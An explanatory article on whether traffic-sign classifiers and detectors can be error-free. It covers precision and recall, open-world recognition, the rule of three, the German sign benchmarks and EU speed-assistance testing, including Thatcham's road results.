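# Can a perception classifier reach perfect precision and recall in the open world? Benchmark scores and performance in use

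## Precision, recall and what a perfect classifier would be

A perception classifier is a computer program that takes the output of a camera or another sensor and identifies what is there. Cars use such programs to read speed limits, clinics use them to look for disease in photographs of the eye, and some schools use them to look for guns on security video. Most are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. A classifier can miss something that is present or report something that is absent. Whether one could avoid both errors, even on a task as narrow as reading traffic signs, involves three questions that people often treat as one: whether an error-free classifier could exist, whether anyone could train one, and whether anyone could show that they had.

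Strictly, a classifier receives a picture already cropped to a single sign and identifies the sign. A detector receives the whole street scene and must first find the signs, usually by drawing a box around each. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. They assembled TS-1M, a collection of over 1.2 million sign images in 454 categories, and cropped the signs out using boxes that came with the source data. An error on TS-1M is therefore always a confusion between one sign and another. A detector can also miss a sign or put a box around an advertisement. A car must both find and identify signs, so errors at each step add up. If it finds 98 percent of signs and correctly identifies 98 percent of those, it gets about 96 percent of all signs right.

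### Counting the errors

Take 100 signs, 40 of them speed limits, and a program whose only job is to pick out the speed limits.

| | Reported as a speed limit | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit signs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Other signs | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the program's reports that were right (36 out of 48, or 75 percent). Recall is the share of the real speed limits that it reported (36 out of 40, or 90 percent). The false positive rate is the share of the other signs that it wrongly reported as speed limits (12 out of 60, or 20 percent). The base rate, the share of cases that are the thing sought, is 40 percent here. Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so a change in the mix of signs does not affect them. Precision uses both rows, so the same program would have lower precision on a road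 with proportionally fewer speed-limit signs, even though it would be no worse at telling signs apart.

Someone also had to decide which row each sign belongs in. These decisions, usually made by human annotators, are the ground truth. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from many earlier datasets. Because those datasets divided signs up differently, the team merged the categories that meant the same thing, then reviewed the resulting list category by category. This is sensible, but it doesn't involve checking a million images one at a time. If a test contains wrong labels, a program can get a perfect score only by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

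The program gives each image a score and reports a speed limit when the score passes a threshold that its designers chose. If they raise the threshold until only 3 of the other signs pass, and 6 more speed limits fall below it, precision rises to 30 out of 33, about 91 percent, and recall drops to 75 percent. If they lower it until all 40 speed limits pass, along with 30 of the other signs, recall is 100 percent and precision is 57 percent. A program can reach perfect recall simply by reporting a speed limit for every image.

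For both to reach 100 percent, the threshold has to sit above the score of every other sign, or there will be a false alarm, and below the score of every speed limit, or there will be a miss. Writing $s(x)$ for the score of image $x$, such a threshold exists only if

$$\min_{x\ \text{a speed limit}} s(x) \;>\; \max_{x\ \text{another sign}} s(x).$$

In the example, a perfect classifier must put all 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of signs in the right order. If one faded "30" scores below one weight-limit sign with a number on it, no threshold gives both perfect precision and perfect recall. The designers must also set the threshold in the gap between the two groups' scores before they see the test scores.

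Researchers usually compare detectors by averaging over all thresholds instead of choosing one. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) report in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that the ranking of detectors changed with the threshold on two other error measures then in use, which is a good reason to average. Researchers also average over how closely the program's box must match the annotator's, from 50 to 95 percent overlap (the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together). So a detector could find every sign, raise no false alarms, and still score below 100 because its boxes were a little loose. An mAP figure also doesn't give the precision and recall at the one threshold a car uses.

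### What counts as one case

Recall and false alarm rates depend on the unit counted, which for a moving car could be frames, physical signs, hours or kilometres. Say a camera takes 30 frames a second and a sign stays in view for one second. If the program reads it correctly in 27 frames, recall per frame is 90 percent. If the car accepts the reading given by most frames, recall per physical sign is 100 percent. Counting per frame can make false alarms seem negligible. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm on one frame in 10,000 comes to about 11 an hour, or one every five or six kilometres at 60 km/h.

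Accuracy measured by distance can also differ from event-based accuracy, which is the share of occasions requiring a new answer on which the system gets it right. If the speed limit changes ten times on a 100-kilometre drive, the car might miss one change and show the wrong limit for a kilometre, until the next sign corrects it. The display would be right for 99 percent of the distance, but its event-based accuracy would be 90 percent.

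Even with still images, a classifier's score depends on whether each image or each kind of sign counts equally. In the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, classified 95.3 percent of the test images correctly, but the unweighted average of its recall in each category was 90.8 percent. For ResNet50, an older and smaller image network, the two figures were 92.6 and 86.3 percent. The first figure is higher for both models because common signs count for more in it, and the models are better at classifying common signs.

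### Closed world and open world

The long tail is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (2025) notes that speed-limit and no-entry signs appear frequently, while wildlife-crossing and icy-road signs are extremely rare. A network has few chances to learn the rare ones. On categories with fewer than 40 test images, and correspondingly few training images, Zhao and colleagues found that ResNet50 scored 83.8 percent, almost nine points below its overall score. CLIP lost only about two and a half points, so a better model can shrink the problem considerably.

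Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The same researchers created such a shift by removing a region's images from the training data and then testing on that region's signs. The choice of model again made a large difference on Polish signs, where ResNet50 scored 84.6 percent and CLIP 97.2 percent after training with no Polish images.

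In both of these cases the correct answer was on the program's list. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, considered cases where it isn't. They observed that most recognition systems assume a closed world, in which the designers know every category in advance and the program picks the most likely one. If a classifier with 454 possible answers is shown a 455th kind of sign, it will be wrong whatever it picks. In an open world, new categories can always appear. Under Bendale and Boult's definition, a system must label an object from a new category as unknown, get a label for it (from people, in their version), and then add the category without starting its training again. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes a measure of "openness" that compares the classes used in training with those in the test, where zero means the problem is completely closed.

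One remedy is to raise the threshold and reject anything the program is unsure of. Bendale and Boult worked out when this helps. They call the region of possible inputs far from every training example "open space". Take one class of sign, and let $A$ be the total (the integral) of the program's scores for that class over open space, and $B$ the total over the remaining region, close to the examples. The open space risk is $A/(A+B)$, the share of the class's total score that falls in open space. If scores always fall with distance from the training examples, some threshold brings this risk down to zero. But an ordinary neural network's scores need not fall in that way, so an unfamiliar sign can still receive a high one. Bendale and Boult also warn that at the zero-risk threshold the program may barely generalise, accepting little beyond near-copies of its training images. It would then reject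 unknown signs but also miss most of the known ones.

Hosoya and colleagues point out a further difficulty for detectors. Recall requires a count of every object present, and nobody can make that count if an unknown object can be anything. It is unclear, for example, whether a car's tyres count as separate objects. Perfect recall therefore has no definite meaning. They propose limiting the unknowns to one family, such as traffic signs. To test this, they took 400 sign classes from around the world and grouped them by how often they appeared in the same images, as a stand-in for regions. They trained detectors on the largest group, 230 classes, and tested them on signs from the other 170. The best of five detectors had an average precision of 51.8 on the known signs and a mean of 9.9 on the unseen ones. The detectors date from 2022 and the figures are now out of date, but they give an idea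 of how different the two tasks were for programs of that generation.

### Three meanings of "perfect"

The weakest claim is that a classifier makes no errors on a finite test set. Anyone who has the labels can check this by counting the errors, and researchers have reported error-free results on German traffic-sign benchmarks.

A stronger claim is that a classifier has zero expected error on a fixed distribution. For example, if an image were drawn at random from all the sign images that one model of car would record in one country in one year, the probability of a wrong answer would be exactly zero. A test without mistakes does not establish this, because a program that errs on average once in 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 1,000. Zero error may also be impossible for any program if some images do not contain enough information to determine the answer.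 The error that remains is called the Bayes error.

The strongest claim of perfection is that a classifier will make no errors under any future conditions, including new signs, new cameras and weather that nobody has recorded. Future conditions are not a fixed population that can be sampled, so there is no single error rate for a test to estimate.

A test with no errors puts an upper bound on the error rate for cases like those tested. If the true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, $p \approx 3/n$. This 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is called the rule of three. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. A test on 100 signs with no errors is compatible with an error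 rate of 3 percent, and one on 10,000 signs with a rate of 0.03 percent. Supporting a claim of less than one error in a million takes about three million trials, all correct.

Drug-safety researchers use the rule because a side effect that no trial patient suffered may still exist. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When a trial reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many patients were followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to signs. Careless ground truth can hide errors, and the sample is often smaller than it seems, because thirty frames of the same sign are not thirty independent trials.

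TS-1M illustrates the bound. Some of its 233,611 test images are altered copies of others, so an error-free run would support a weaker bound than the one in 78,000 that the image count seems to imply. For a single category with 39 test images, an error-free run would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 8 percent. No classifier has achieved an error-free run on the full test set. The best result Zhao and colleagues report is 97.0 percent, or about 7,000 errors, from LLaVA, a vision-and-language model they trained with written descriptions of the signs.

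### Signs on paper and signs on the road

If any perception task allows perfection, recognising traffic signs ought to be a good candidate, because a treaty governs their appearance, which is true of few other things a camera has to recognise. The United Nations' *Convention on road signs and signals* (1978), concluded in Vienna in 1968, commits its members to a common system. Where it prescribes a sign for a rule, they may not use a different one. They must limit the number of sign types to what is "strictly necessary" and place signs where drivers can recognise them "easily and in time". Each class of sign has characteristic shapes and colours, with symbols used instead of words wherever possible. Members also undertake to prohibit boards that people might confuse with signs. An optimist can reasonably conclude that the list of signs is finite, and that the remaining errors come from too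 little data or weak models, both of which engineers know how to improve.

The same treaty supports the sceptic's case too. States may use any sign that fits the system where the treaty prescribes none. They may depart from the rules temporarily, on certain sections of road, to experiment. They had fifteen years to replace old signs, and could keep them up beside the new ones in the meantime. A panel in the national language under a sign can restrict it to certain vehicles or hours. The list of signs also changes. *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a post on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap, gives 12 November 2026 as the date when a large set of amendments takes effect in every member state except Chile and the Netherlands. Whether signs are "few in kind" also depends on who draws up the list. The 22 earlier datasets that Zhao and colleagues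 compare have from 8 to 313 classes.

Amendments come with dates, so a manufacturer can retrain its classifier in time, and a new warning sign should still have the shape of a warning sign. This is a fair answer to most of the concerns above, but it works less well for things that no authority announces, such as snow across half a panel, a sticker over a digit, or a sign that a lorry has knocked round to face the wrong road. Each of these may be rare enough to make little difference to an average score, but a classifier that was perfect under any future conditions would have to handle all of them, at least by recognising when it could not tell.

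## The German traffic-sign benchmarks and their perfect scores

Before 2011 it was hard to tell how well computers could read traffic signs, because each research group tested its program on its own images. One group had reported 95 percent on 98 images of British signs, and another 95.5 percent on about 36,000 images from Spain. The Spanish test was larger, but that group may have put photographs of the same physical sign in both its training and its test data, which would let a program score well by memorizing signs from the training data. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues review this earlier work in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) and describe the public test they built to replace these separate tests, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. It tests only classification, on cropped images.

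### How the recognition test was built

The researchers, most of them at the Ruhr University in Bochum, drove around Germany in March, October and November 2010 and recorded about ten hours of video, all in daytime. The video showed 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, and the team labelled 144,769 images of them by hand. They called the images from one drive past one sign a "track". They discarded every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine tracks, then kept 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. This left 51,840 images of 1,728 signs in 43 classes.

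The team fixed the number of pictures per track because a car slowly approaching a stop sign can record 250 nearly identical pictures of it, and such signs would otherwise have dominated the data. The team also wanted to put half of each class into a training set, a quarter into a validation set (for tuning) and a quarter into the test, which would have left a class of four signs with only one in the test.

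But the same rules removed most of the rare cases. They eliminated 27 of the 70 classes, each with at most eight tracks, so these classes account for at most 216 of the 2,416 signs. This is a typical long tail, with 39 percent of the classes making up less than 9 percent of the signs. A classifier that could recognize only the other 43 classes would have misclassified all of these signs with no effect on its benchmark score.

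At least 472 of the 688 signs must have been discarded for the other reason, that their tracks had fewer than 30 images. At the camera's 25 frames a second, 30 images take 1.2 seconds. The camera saw these signs only briefly, for example because the car was going fast, but a car's sign reader still has to handle them.

The researchers avoided the possible flaw in the Spanish test by putting all 30 images of a sign into the same set. The 12,630 test images therefore show 421 physical signs, none of which appears in the training data. A class with nine signs, the minimum for inclusion, would have had about two in the test set.

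### A committee against people

More than 20 teams entered the first round, held online in early 2011, and the best score was 98.98 percent. Teams could submit as often as they liked and saw their scores at once. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that a few teams flooded the leaderboard with entries that probably differed only in their settings, which amounts to tuning a program to the test. The organisers had to introduce a limit of ten submissions. They also had trouble measuring human performance, because their software moved to the next picture as soon as a person clicked, and some people reported clicking by accident. The final, at a neural-network conference later that year, used images that no team had seen.

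A team from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won with a committee of convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns in an image and then combinations of those patterns. The team made four extra copies of the training images, each with a different contrast adjustment, and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the images throughout training. Each network took about two hours to train and the whole committee took about 50 hours, which suggests around 25 networks. Combining their outputs reduces the effect of any one network's mistakes.

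The organisers ran two new experiments with people. In the first, 32 people each classified about 400 randomly chosen test images, so that together they covered every image once. They saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast. This design has a weakness, because some people may have received harder images than others. In the second experiment, the organisers gave eight people the same 500 images, then asked the best performer to classify the whole test set over several sessions.

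| | Correct | Errors among 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| Best later entry | 99.71% | about 37 |
| IDSIA committee | 99.46% | about 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Second-placed network in 2011 | 98.31% | about 213 |

This was an impressive result for 2011, but the committee's advantage over the best person came entirely from speed-limit signs, which made up about a third of the images. The committee got 99.47 percent of them right and the best person 98.32 percent, or roughly 22 errors against 71. On all the other signs combined, the person made fewer errors, about 28 against 46. Most of the human errors were on small, distant signs with hard-to-read digits, which a driver would usually see better a second later. The best person made no errors on signs more than 45 pixels across, whereas the programs got somewhat worse on the closest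 signs, probably because of motion blur.

Stallkamp and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the committee and the best person (p = 0.014). But their calculation treats the images as independent trials, and errors on images of the same sign tend to occur together. One diamond-shaped right-of-way sign caused more than 15 percent of the committee's errors, at least 11 images, because the camera had overexposed it, which mostly erased its yellow centre. Three such signs would account for the whole difference. Two other errors came from inaccurate annotations that left the sign off-centre.

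The later entry in the table, from a team in Seville, appears on the official leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*. The team's network includes spatial transformers, which learn to shift, scale and straighten an image before it is classified. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute behind the benchmark, stopped taking submissions in April 2019, so 99.71 percent remains the official record. Even if an entry had made no errors, the rule of three would have to be applied to the 421 signs, not the 12,630 images. The upper bound on the error rate would then be about 0.7 percent of signs, 30 times the bound calculated from the images.

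### The detection benchmark of 2013

With scores this high, the organisers turned to the harder problem of finding signs in a street scene. The Institut für Neuroinformatik wrote in its announcement of the new competition that current algorithms could reliably recognise signs in cropped images. Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues went a little further in *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (2013), writing that one might regard the classification problem "as solved". They were assuming that another program had already found the sign perfectly.

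Their German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark consists of 900 photographs of roads near Bochum, containing 1,206 signs. The training set has 600 photographs, and the test set has the other 300, which contain 360 signs. Most signs appear only once in the collection, so the 360 test signs are close to 360 separate trials, an improvement on the first benchmark. The competition scored only three categories: prohibitory signs (round with a red border, including speed limits), danger signs (triangular) and mandatory signs (round and blue). A detection counted only if the program's box overlapped the annotator's by at least 60 percent.

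Eighteen teams submitted over 110 sets of results in February and March 2013. No team scored 100 percent in all three sign categories, though each category had at least one perfect score. Three teams scored 100 percent on prohibitory signs. One of them, VISICS, also scored 100 percent on danger signs but 96.98 percent on mandatory signs. Another, from Harbin, scored 100 percent on mandatory signs and 99.91 percent on danger signs.

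VISICS used a pedestrian-detection method developed by other researchers. It splits the image into ten "channels", three for colour and seven for the strength and direction of edges. It then slides a small window across the image and adds up the channel values in many rectangles inside it. A large set of simple decision trees uses these sums to decide whether the window contains a sign. The method suits signs well because they are rigid and have standard shapes and colours. The detector handled 2.5 images a second, while the Harbin team's took several seconds per image, too slow for a car. The organisers deliberately left speed out of the scoring, which used the area under the precision-recall curve. A score of 100 percent therefore means that some threshold would have given full recall with no false positives, though not that the team had chosen it in advance.

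There were very probably 161 prohibitory signs. In published results, three simpler detectors found 98.8, 91.3 and 55.3 percent of them at a low threshold. Each percentage must be a whole number of signs divided by the same total, and 161 is the only total below 240 that fits all three (159, 147 and 89 signs found). A total of 240 or more is very unlikely, because Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, counts 396 prohibitory signs among 852 labelled ones, apparently in the training photographs, and the same proportion of 360 would be about 167.

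By the rule of three, a detector that found all 161 signs could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.9 percent, or one sign in 54. Similarly, a detector that raised no false alarms in 300 photographs could still raise one in every 100. On video at 25 frames a second, that would be one false alarm every four seconds, unless a later step filtered them out.

### A check on American roads

Team VISICS suggested that the detection problem was largely solved. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads*, tested this by writing their own version of the team's method. They first tried it on the German prohibitory signs, where VISICS had found every sign. Their version found 93 percent, with 0.07 false positives per image, or about 11 missed signs and 21 false alarms on this test. They attributed the difference to parameter settings, which seems plausible because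 they came much closer to the original score a year later. The perfect score therefore belonged to one carefully tuned program, and a competent group using the same published method could not count on matching it.

Next they trained the detector on American signs and tested it on new footage of American roads.

| Signs | Found | False positives per frame |
|---|---|---|
| German prohibitory | 93% | 0.07 |
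| US stop | 93.6% | 0.09 |
| US warning | 89.2% | 0.09 |
| US speed limit | 47.7% | 1.64 |

The detector found American stop signs and warning signs about as well as it found German signs. American stop signs are red octagons, much like European ones, and the warning signs are mostly yellow diamonds. The detector missed over half of the American speed limit signs, which are white rectangles with black lettering, while raising about five false alarms for every three frames. A person could easily read many of the signs it missed.

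The detector had been trained on American speed-limit signs, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of exposure. Møgelmose and colleagues blame the sign's design, which has no strong colour and a shape shared by many other objects. That explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. There was also a distribution shift, because the training images came from an older collection, filmed with several cameras and often at lower resolution than the test footage.

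Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, returned to the problem with more images, filmed the training and test footage with the same camera setup, and evened out the contrast and colours. The area under the precision-recall curve for speed limits rose from 23.5 to a little under 90, with essentially the same method. Because they changed several things at once, we can't tell how much each one helped, but the 2014 result was clearly not the method's limit. On the German prohibitory signs, their two detectors now scored 99.58 and 99.86, and one of them was perfect on danger signs. They still considered American speed limits an open problem. Both detectors are over a decade old, so their scores give little idea of what current programs can do, but they show that a method with a perfect score on one country's signs could need substantial work before it was useful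 on another's.

### Following a sign from frame to frame

A car sees the same sign many times as it approaches, an advantage that the German detection benchmark did not allow for. In their 2014 work, Møgelmose and colleagues added a tracker, which predicts where a sign will appear in the next frame and links detections of the same sign. It reports a sign only after three consecutive detections. On test video, the tracker found 76 of the 77 physical stop signs and reported two that weren't there. It found 60 of the 62 warning signs, with one false report. The researchers argued that tracking probably mattered more than gaining the last two or three percentage points in detection. They did not try the tracker on speed-limit signs, because the detector found too few of them.

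The tracker made a large practical difference, especially to false alarms, but repeated looks at a sign did not eliminate misses. There were 682 individual detections of stop signs, about nine per sign. If the detector had missed each frame independently 6.4 percent of the time, the chance of getting fewer than three detections in nine frames would have been far below one in a million. The actual loss rates were much higher, at one sign in 77 and two in 62. Either those signs were in view too briefly, or something about them, such as poor light, made the detector miss them in frame after frame, as overexposure did with the right-of-way sign in the 2011 test. The samples are also small, so one miss in 77 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 percent.

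### A perfect score from an imperfect detector

A detector can do worse in use than on a benchmark without any change of country, camera or weather. Suppose that it misses 0.003 percent of signs, three in every 100,000, and that the signs it meets in use are exactly like the test signs. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of finding all 360 signs in a test is

$$(1 - 0.00003)^{360} \approx 0.989.$$

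So this detector gets a perfect score about 99 times in 100. If it were installed in 100,000 cars that each pass 100 signs a day, it would miss about 300 of the 10 million signs they pass daily. The test was carried out correctly, but it had far too few signs to reveal an error that rare.

Much worse detectors also have a fair chance of a perfect score, particularly if only the 161 prohibitory signs count.

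| True miss rate | Chance of a perfect score on 161 signs | Chance of a perfect score on 360 signs | Expected misses in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 85% | 70% | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 45% | 16% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 3% | 100,000 |

A detector that misses one sign in 100 would still find all 161 in one attempt out of five. Eighteen teams competed and each could submit several versions, so some of the perfect scores may be partly due to luck. The organisers reduced this risk by limiting uploads and by scoring entries on only part of the test set until the competition ended.

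Researchers still use the benchmark. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) tests a new detector on an extended version with 190 test signs, and describes the scenes as relatively simple compared with those in newer collections from China and Bangladesh. An error-free result on 190 signs would put the miss rate below 1.6 percent.

To support a claim that it misses less than 0.003 percent of signs, a detector would have to find every one of about 100,000 different signs. At the rate the Bochum team passed signs in 2010, collecting that many would take a little over 400 hours of driving, which is quite feasible for a car manufacturer. Labelling them would take more work. The team labelled about 60 images per sign, so 100,000 signs would need some six million, although one good image of each would be enough for a test like that of 2013. The labels would also have to be more accurate than usual, since a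 single wrong one could add an error to an otherwise error-free run.

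## Speed-limit recognition in cars sold in Europe

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which works out the speed limit, shows it to the driver and reacts when the car exceeds it. Carmakers have therefore had to make sign recognition work on ordinary roads, and independent groups have tested it. The cars in these tests showed the wrong limit far more often than the German benchmark scores would suggest, partly because of how the testers counted and partly because a car has to work out which limit applies, which takes more than reading a sign.

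New models had to have the system two years earlier, from July 2022, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. Sources disagree about Great Britain. Awan's *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (2026) and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* both report that ISA became compulsory in the UK in July 2024 too. This seems to be wrong for Great Britain, because in September 2025 the road-safety charity Brake was still asking the government to make ISA mandatory, according to its *vehicle safety technology* (2025). Manufacturers fit ISA to many cars sold there anyway.

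### How a car works out the limit

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* sets out the EU's requirements. It leaves the choice of technology to manufacturers, but describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps as the state of the art. The camera reads signs, including temporary ones at roadworks that no map contains. The map stores the limit for each stretch of road, and positioning identifies which stretch the car is on. The map is most useful where there is no number to read. In many countries, for example, a town-name sign changes the limit without stating it.

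The camera and the map will sometimes give different limits. The preamble to the regulation states that a real sign with a number on it should "always take precedence" over other information in the car. But if the camera reports 30 and the map has 50, the map may be out of date, the camera may have misread the sign, or the sign may belong to a side road. Giving the sign precedence produces the right answer only in the first case, so the manufacturer's software has to determine which case applies. If the system can't establish a limit, it may display an assumed one with a question mark beside it.

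Old maps make such conflicts more common. In *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* (2024), Schwarzer reported that many cars received new map data only every year and a half. The regulation requires updates at least once a year for systems that depend on maps, and manufacturers must keep the system reliable for 14 years after they build the car.

A wrong speed limit on the display can cause either of a classifier's two basic errors, a false alarm or a miss. If the display shows 30 on a 50 km/h road, a driver doing a legal 50 gets a false alarm, which sounds after three seconds in cars with an audible warning. If it shows 50 in a 30 zone, a driver doing 50 gets no warning. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

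### The EU approval test

Before a manufacturer can sell a model, a testing organisation must put its intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system through several tests. In one, examiners drive past at least three different speed-limit signs that are missing from the car's map. The display must show the correct number within two seconds after the car passes each sign. A similar test uses at least three signs that change the limit without stating a number.

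These samples are very small. A system that correctly read only 80 percent of such signs would have about an even chance of passing a three-sign test ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The manufacturer must also submit documents showing that the system can handle all the other speed-limit signs in an official catalogue of the signs used in each member state.

The larger test is a drive of 400 km on public roads. Towns, country roads and motorways (or similar fast roads) must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15 percent must be in darkness. The examiners may stop after 300 km if the score has become stable. They calculate the score as

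$$TP_D = \frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the distance over which the system had the correct limit and $d_{\text{total}}$ is the whole distance that counts. The score must be at least 90 percent overall and at least 80 percent on each type of road. A car can therefore have the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km and still pass.

The regulation forbids examiners from combining the test on numbered signs with the 400 km drive, so nobody has to time the display at every change of limit during the drive. Press accounts, however, often present the two-second rule and the 90 percent rule as parts of one test.

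The test conditions are also close to a closed world. The signs come from a fixed catalogue, and the requirements cover signs that are undamaged, uncovered and correctly placed, in weather that doesn't hide them. If the national limit depends on something like rain or the time of day, the system may use the limit for the most common condition, and examiners count this as correct. A system could therefore score 100 percent and still show some wrong limits. The Commission reasons that ISA is a "best-effort" aid, that the driver remains responsible, and that a system should not have to interpret signs better than an average person. This is a reasonable standard for an aid, but passing the test is weak evidence that a system is close to error-free.

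### Thatcham Research's tests of three cars

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that rates cars for insurers, published results for three models. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, Thatcham's team spent over three weeks driving an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 on many kinds of road, covering a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km). The team measured accuracy by distance, as in the EU test, and also recorded whether the display was correct each time the limit changed. They did not count a delay of up to two seconds as an error.

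| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars were above the EU's 90 percent threshold when measured by distance. But the MG got about one in four limit changes wrong, and even the BMW got about one in ten wrong. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver-assistance systems, suggested that cars should have to get at least 90 percent of limit changes right to be approved, which only the BMW would have done.

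Awan, Autocar and Auto Express report Thatcham's percentages without the number of limit changes behind them. If each car met only 200 changes, the MG's figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain its difference from the BMW. The Tesla's position relative to the BMW would be less certain. Thatcham regards the three systems as representative of 10 percent of those in new cars, which leaves most of the market untested. It also has an interest in the subject, since it will use such results in a new risk rating for insurers. That gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate errors, but it benefits if people consider official approval insufficient. None of the three reports includes a reply from a manufacturer or a regulator.

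Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, had been fairly lenient about the same cars. Autocar notes that Euro NCAP had called the speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, with which it grouped the i5. Euro NCAP is now moving to much longer road tests, of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

### Accuracy by distance and by limit change

A few short-lived errors can produce a gap as wide as the MG's. Suppose a car drives 100 km, the limit changes 20 times, and the display is wrong after 5 of those changes, for 1.7 km each time. The display is wrong for 8.5 km in total, so its accuracy is 91.5 percent by distance. But it got 15 of the 20 changes right, so its event-based accuracy is 75 percent, and both scores are nearly the same as the MG's.

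More generally, let $e$ be the share of limit changes that the system gets wrong, $w$ the average distance for which each error lasts, and $L$ the average distance between changes. Then

$$\text{share of distance wrong} = e \times \frac{w}{L}.$$

In the example, the error rate by distance is 25 percent × 1.7/5, or 8.5 percent. If every error lasted for an average stretch of 5 km, both measures of accuracy would be 75 percent. If the car corrected each error after 200 metres, accuracy by distance would rise to 99 percent, while event-based accuracy would stay at 75 percent.

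This formula also gives an estimate of how long errors lasted in Thatcham's tests, assuming each began at a change of limit. The MG was wrong over 8.7 percent of the distance and at 25.7 percent of changes, so its average error lasted about a third of the distance between changes. For the BMW it was about a sixth, and for the Tesla about an eighth. The Tesla was wrong at more changes than the BMW but tended to correct itself sooner, so their scores by distance are almost the same.

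In principle, a system can score highly on the official measure even if it is late to display every change of limit. If the limit changed every 5 km on the 400 km approval drive, and the display was half a kilometre late at each of the 80 changes, it would be wrong for 40 km and score exactly 90 percent. The regulation offers some protection by requiring examiners to check that the system adopts each new limit within "a reasonable distance", but it gives no figure for the long drive.

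Accuracy by distance estimates the probability that the display is right at a random point on the road, which still matters if the car uses the limit to control its speed. But long stretches of motorway with a constant limit raise the score without testing recognition much, and a driver who has been on such a road for twenty minutes already knows the limit. The display is most useful just after a change, so event-based accuracy is a better guide to whether people can rely on it.

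Event-based accuracy resembles recall, because every missed change lowers it. Neither of Thatcham's measures is equivalent to precision, the share of newly displayed limits that were correct. If a car briefly showed 100 mph in the middle of a long 60 mph stretch, its event-based score would not change and its distance-based score would barely fall. Yet the car might accelerate sharply if adaptive cruise control were using the displayed limit.

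All three cars showed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, on multiple occasions. Al-Ani recommends that manufacturers filter out values that aren't legal limits in the country. This should be easy, because the list of legal limits is short and fixed, and it would improve precision. However, it wouldn't help when the car shows 30 mph instead of 40 mph, and the car would still have to find the correct limit after rejecting an impossible one.

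Both measures also count all wrong limits equally, however large the error. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. So the BMW, which was right most often, did not necessarily make the least dangerous errors.

### Reading a sign and applying it

A car can get the speed limit wrong because it misreads or misses a sign, or because it reads the sign correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the limit. For example, it might correctly read a "30" sign on a slip road but apply that limit while staying on the motorway. Auto Express' headline describes the errors as failures to read road signs, which covers only the first kind.

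On the road, Schwarzer found errors both in reading signs and in working out which limit applied. A BMW iX2 failed to read an electronic sign above a motorway when the sun was low, the only error he reports for that car. Other cars treated the speed marking on the back of a lorry as the limit for the road. Their cameras had read the number correctly, but the number was the lorry's own limit. A Tesla Model Y didn't recognise town-name signs, which change the limit without showing a number, so the car has to apply the limit for towns.

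Thatcham's results probably also mix errors in reading signs with errors in applying them. Al-Ani said that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs, which suggests errors in reading, and did badly in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, which suggests errors in applying. Some of the impossible limits may also have come from real signs, since British car parks and other private sites often have 5 or 10 mph signs, though that doesn't easily explain a reading of 100 mph. Without a count of each type of error, we can't tell how much of the MG's 25.7 percent error rate was due to its camera.

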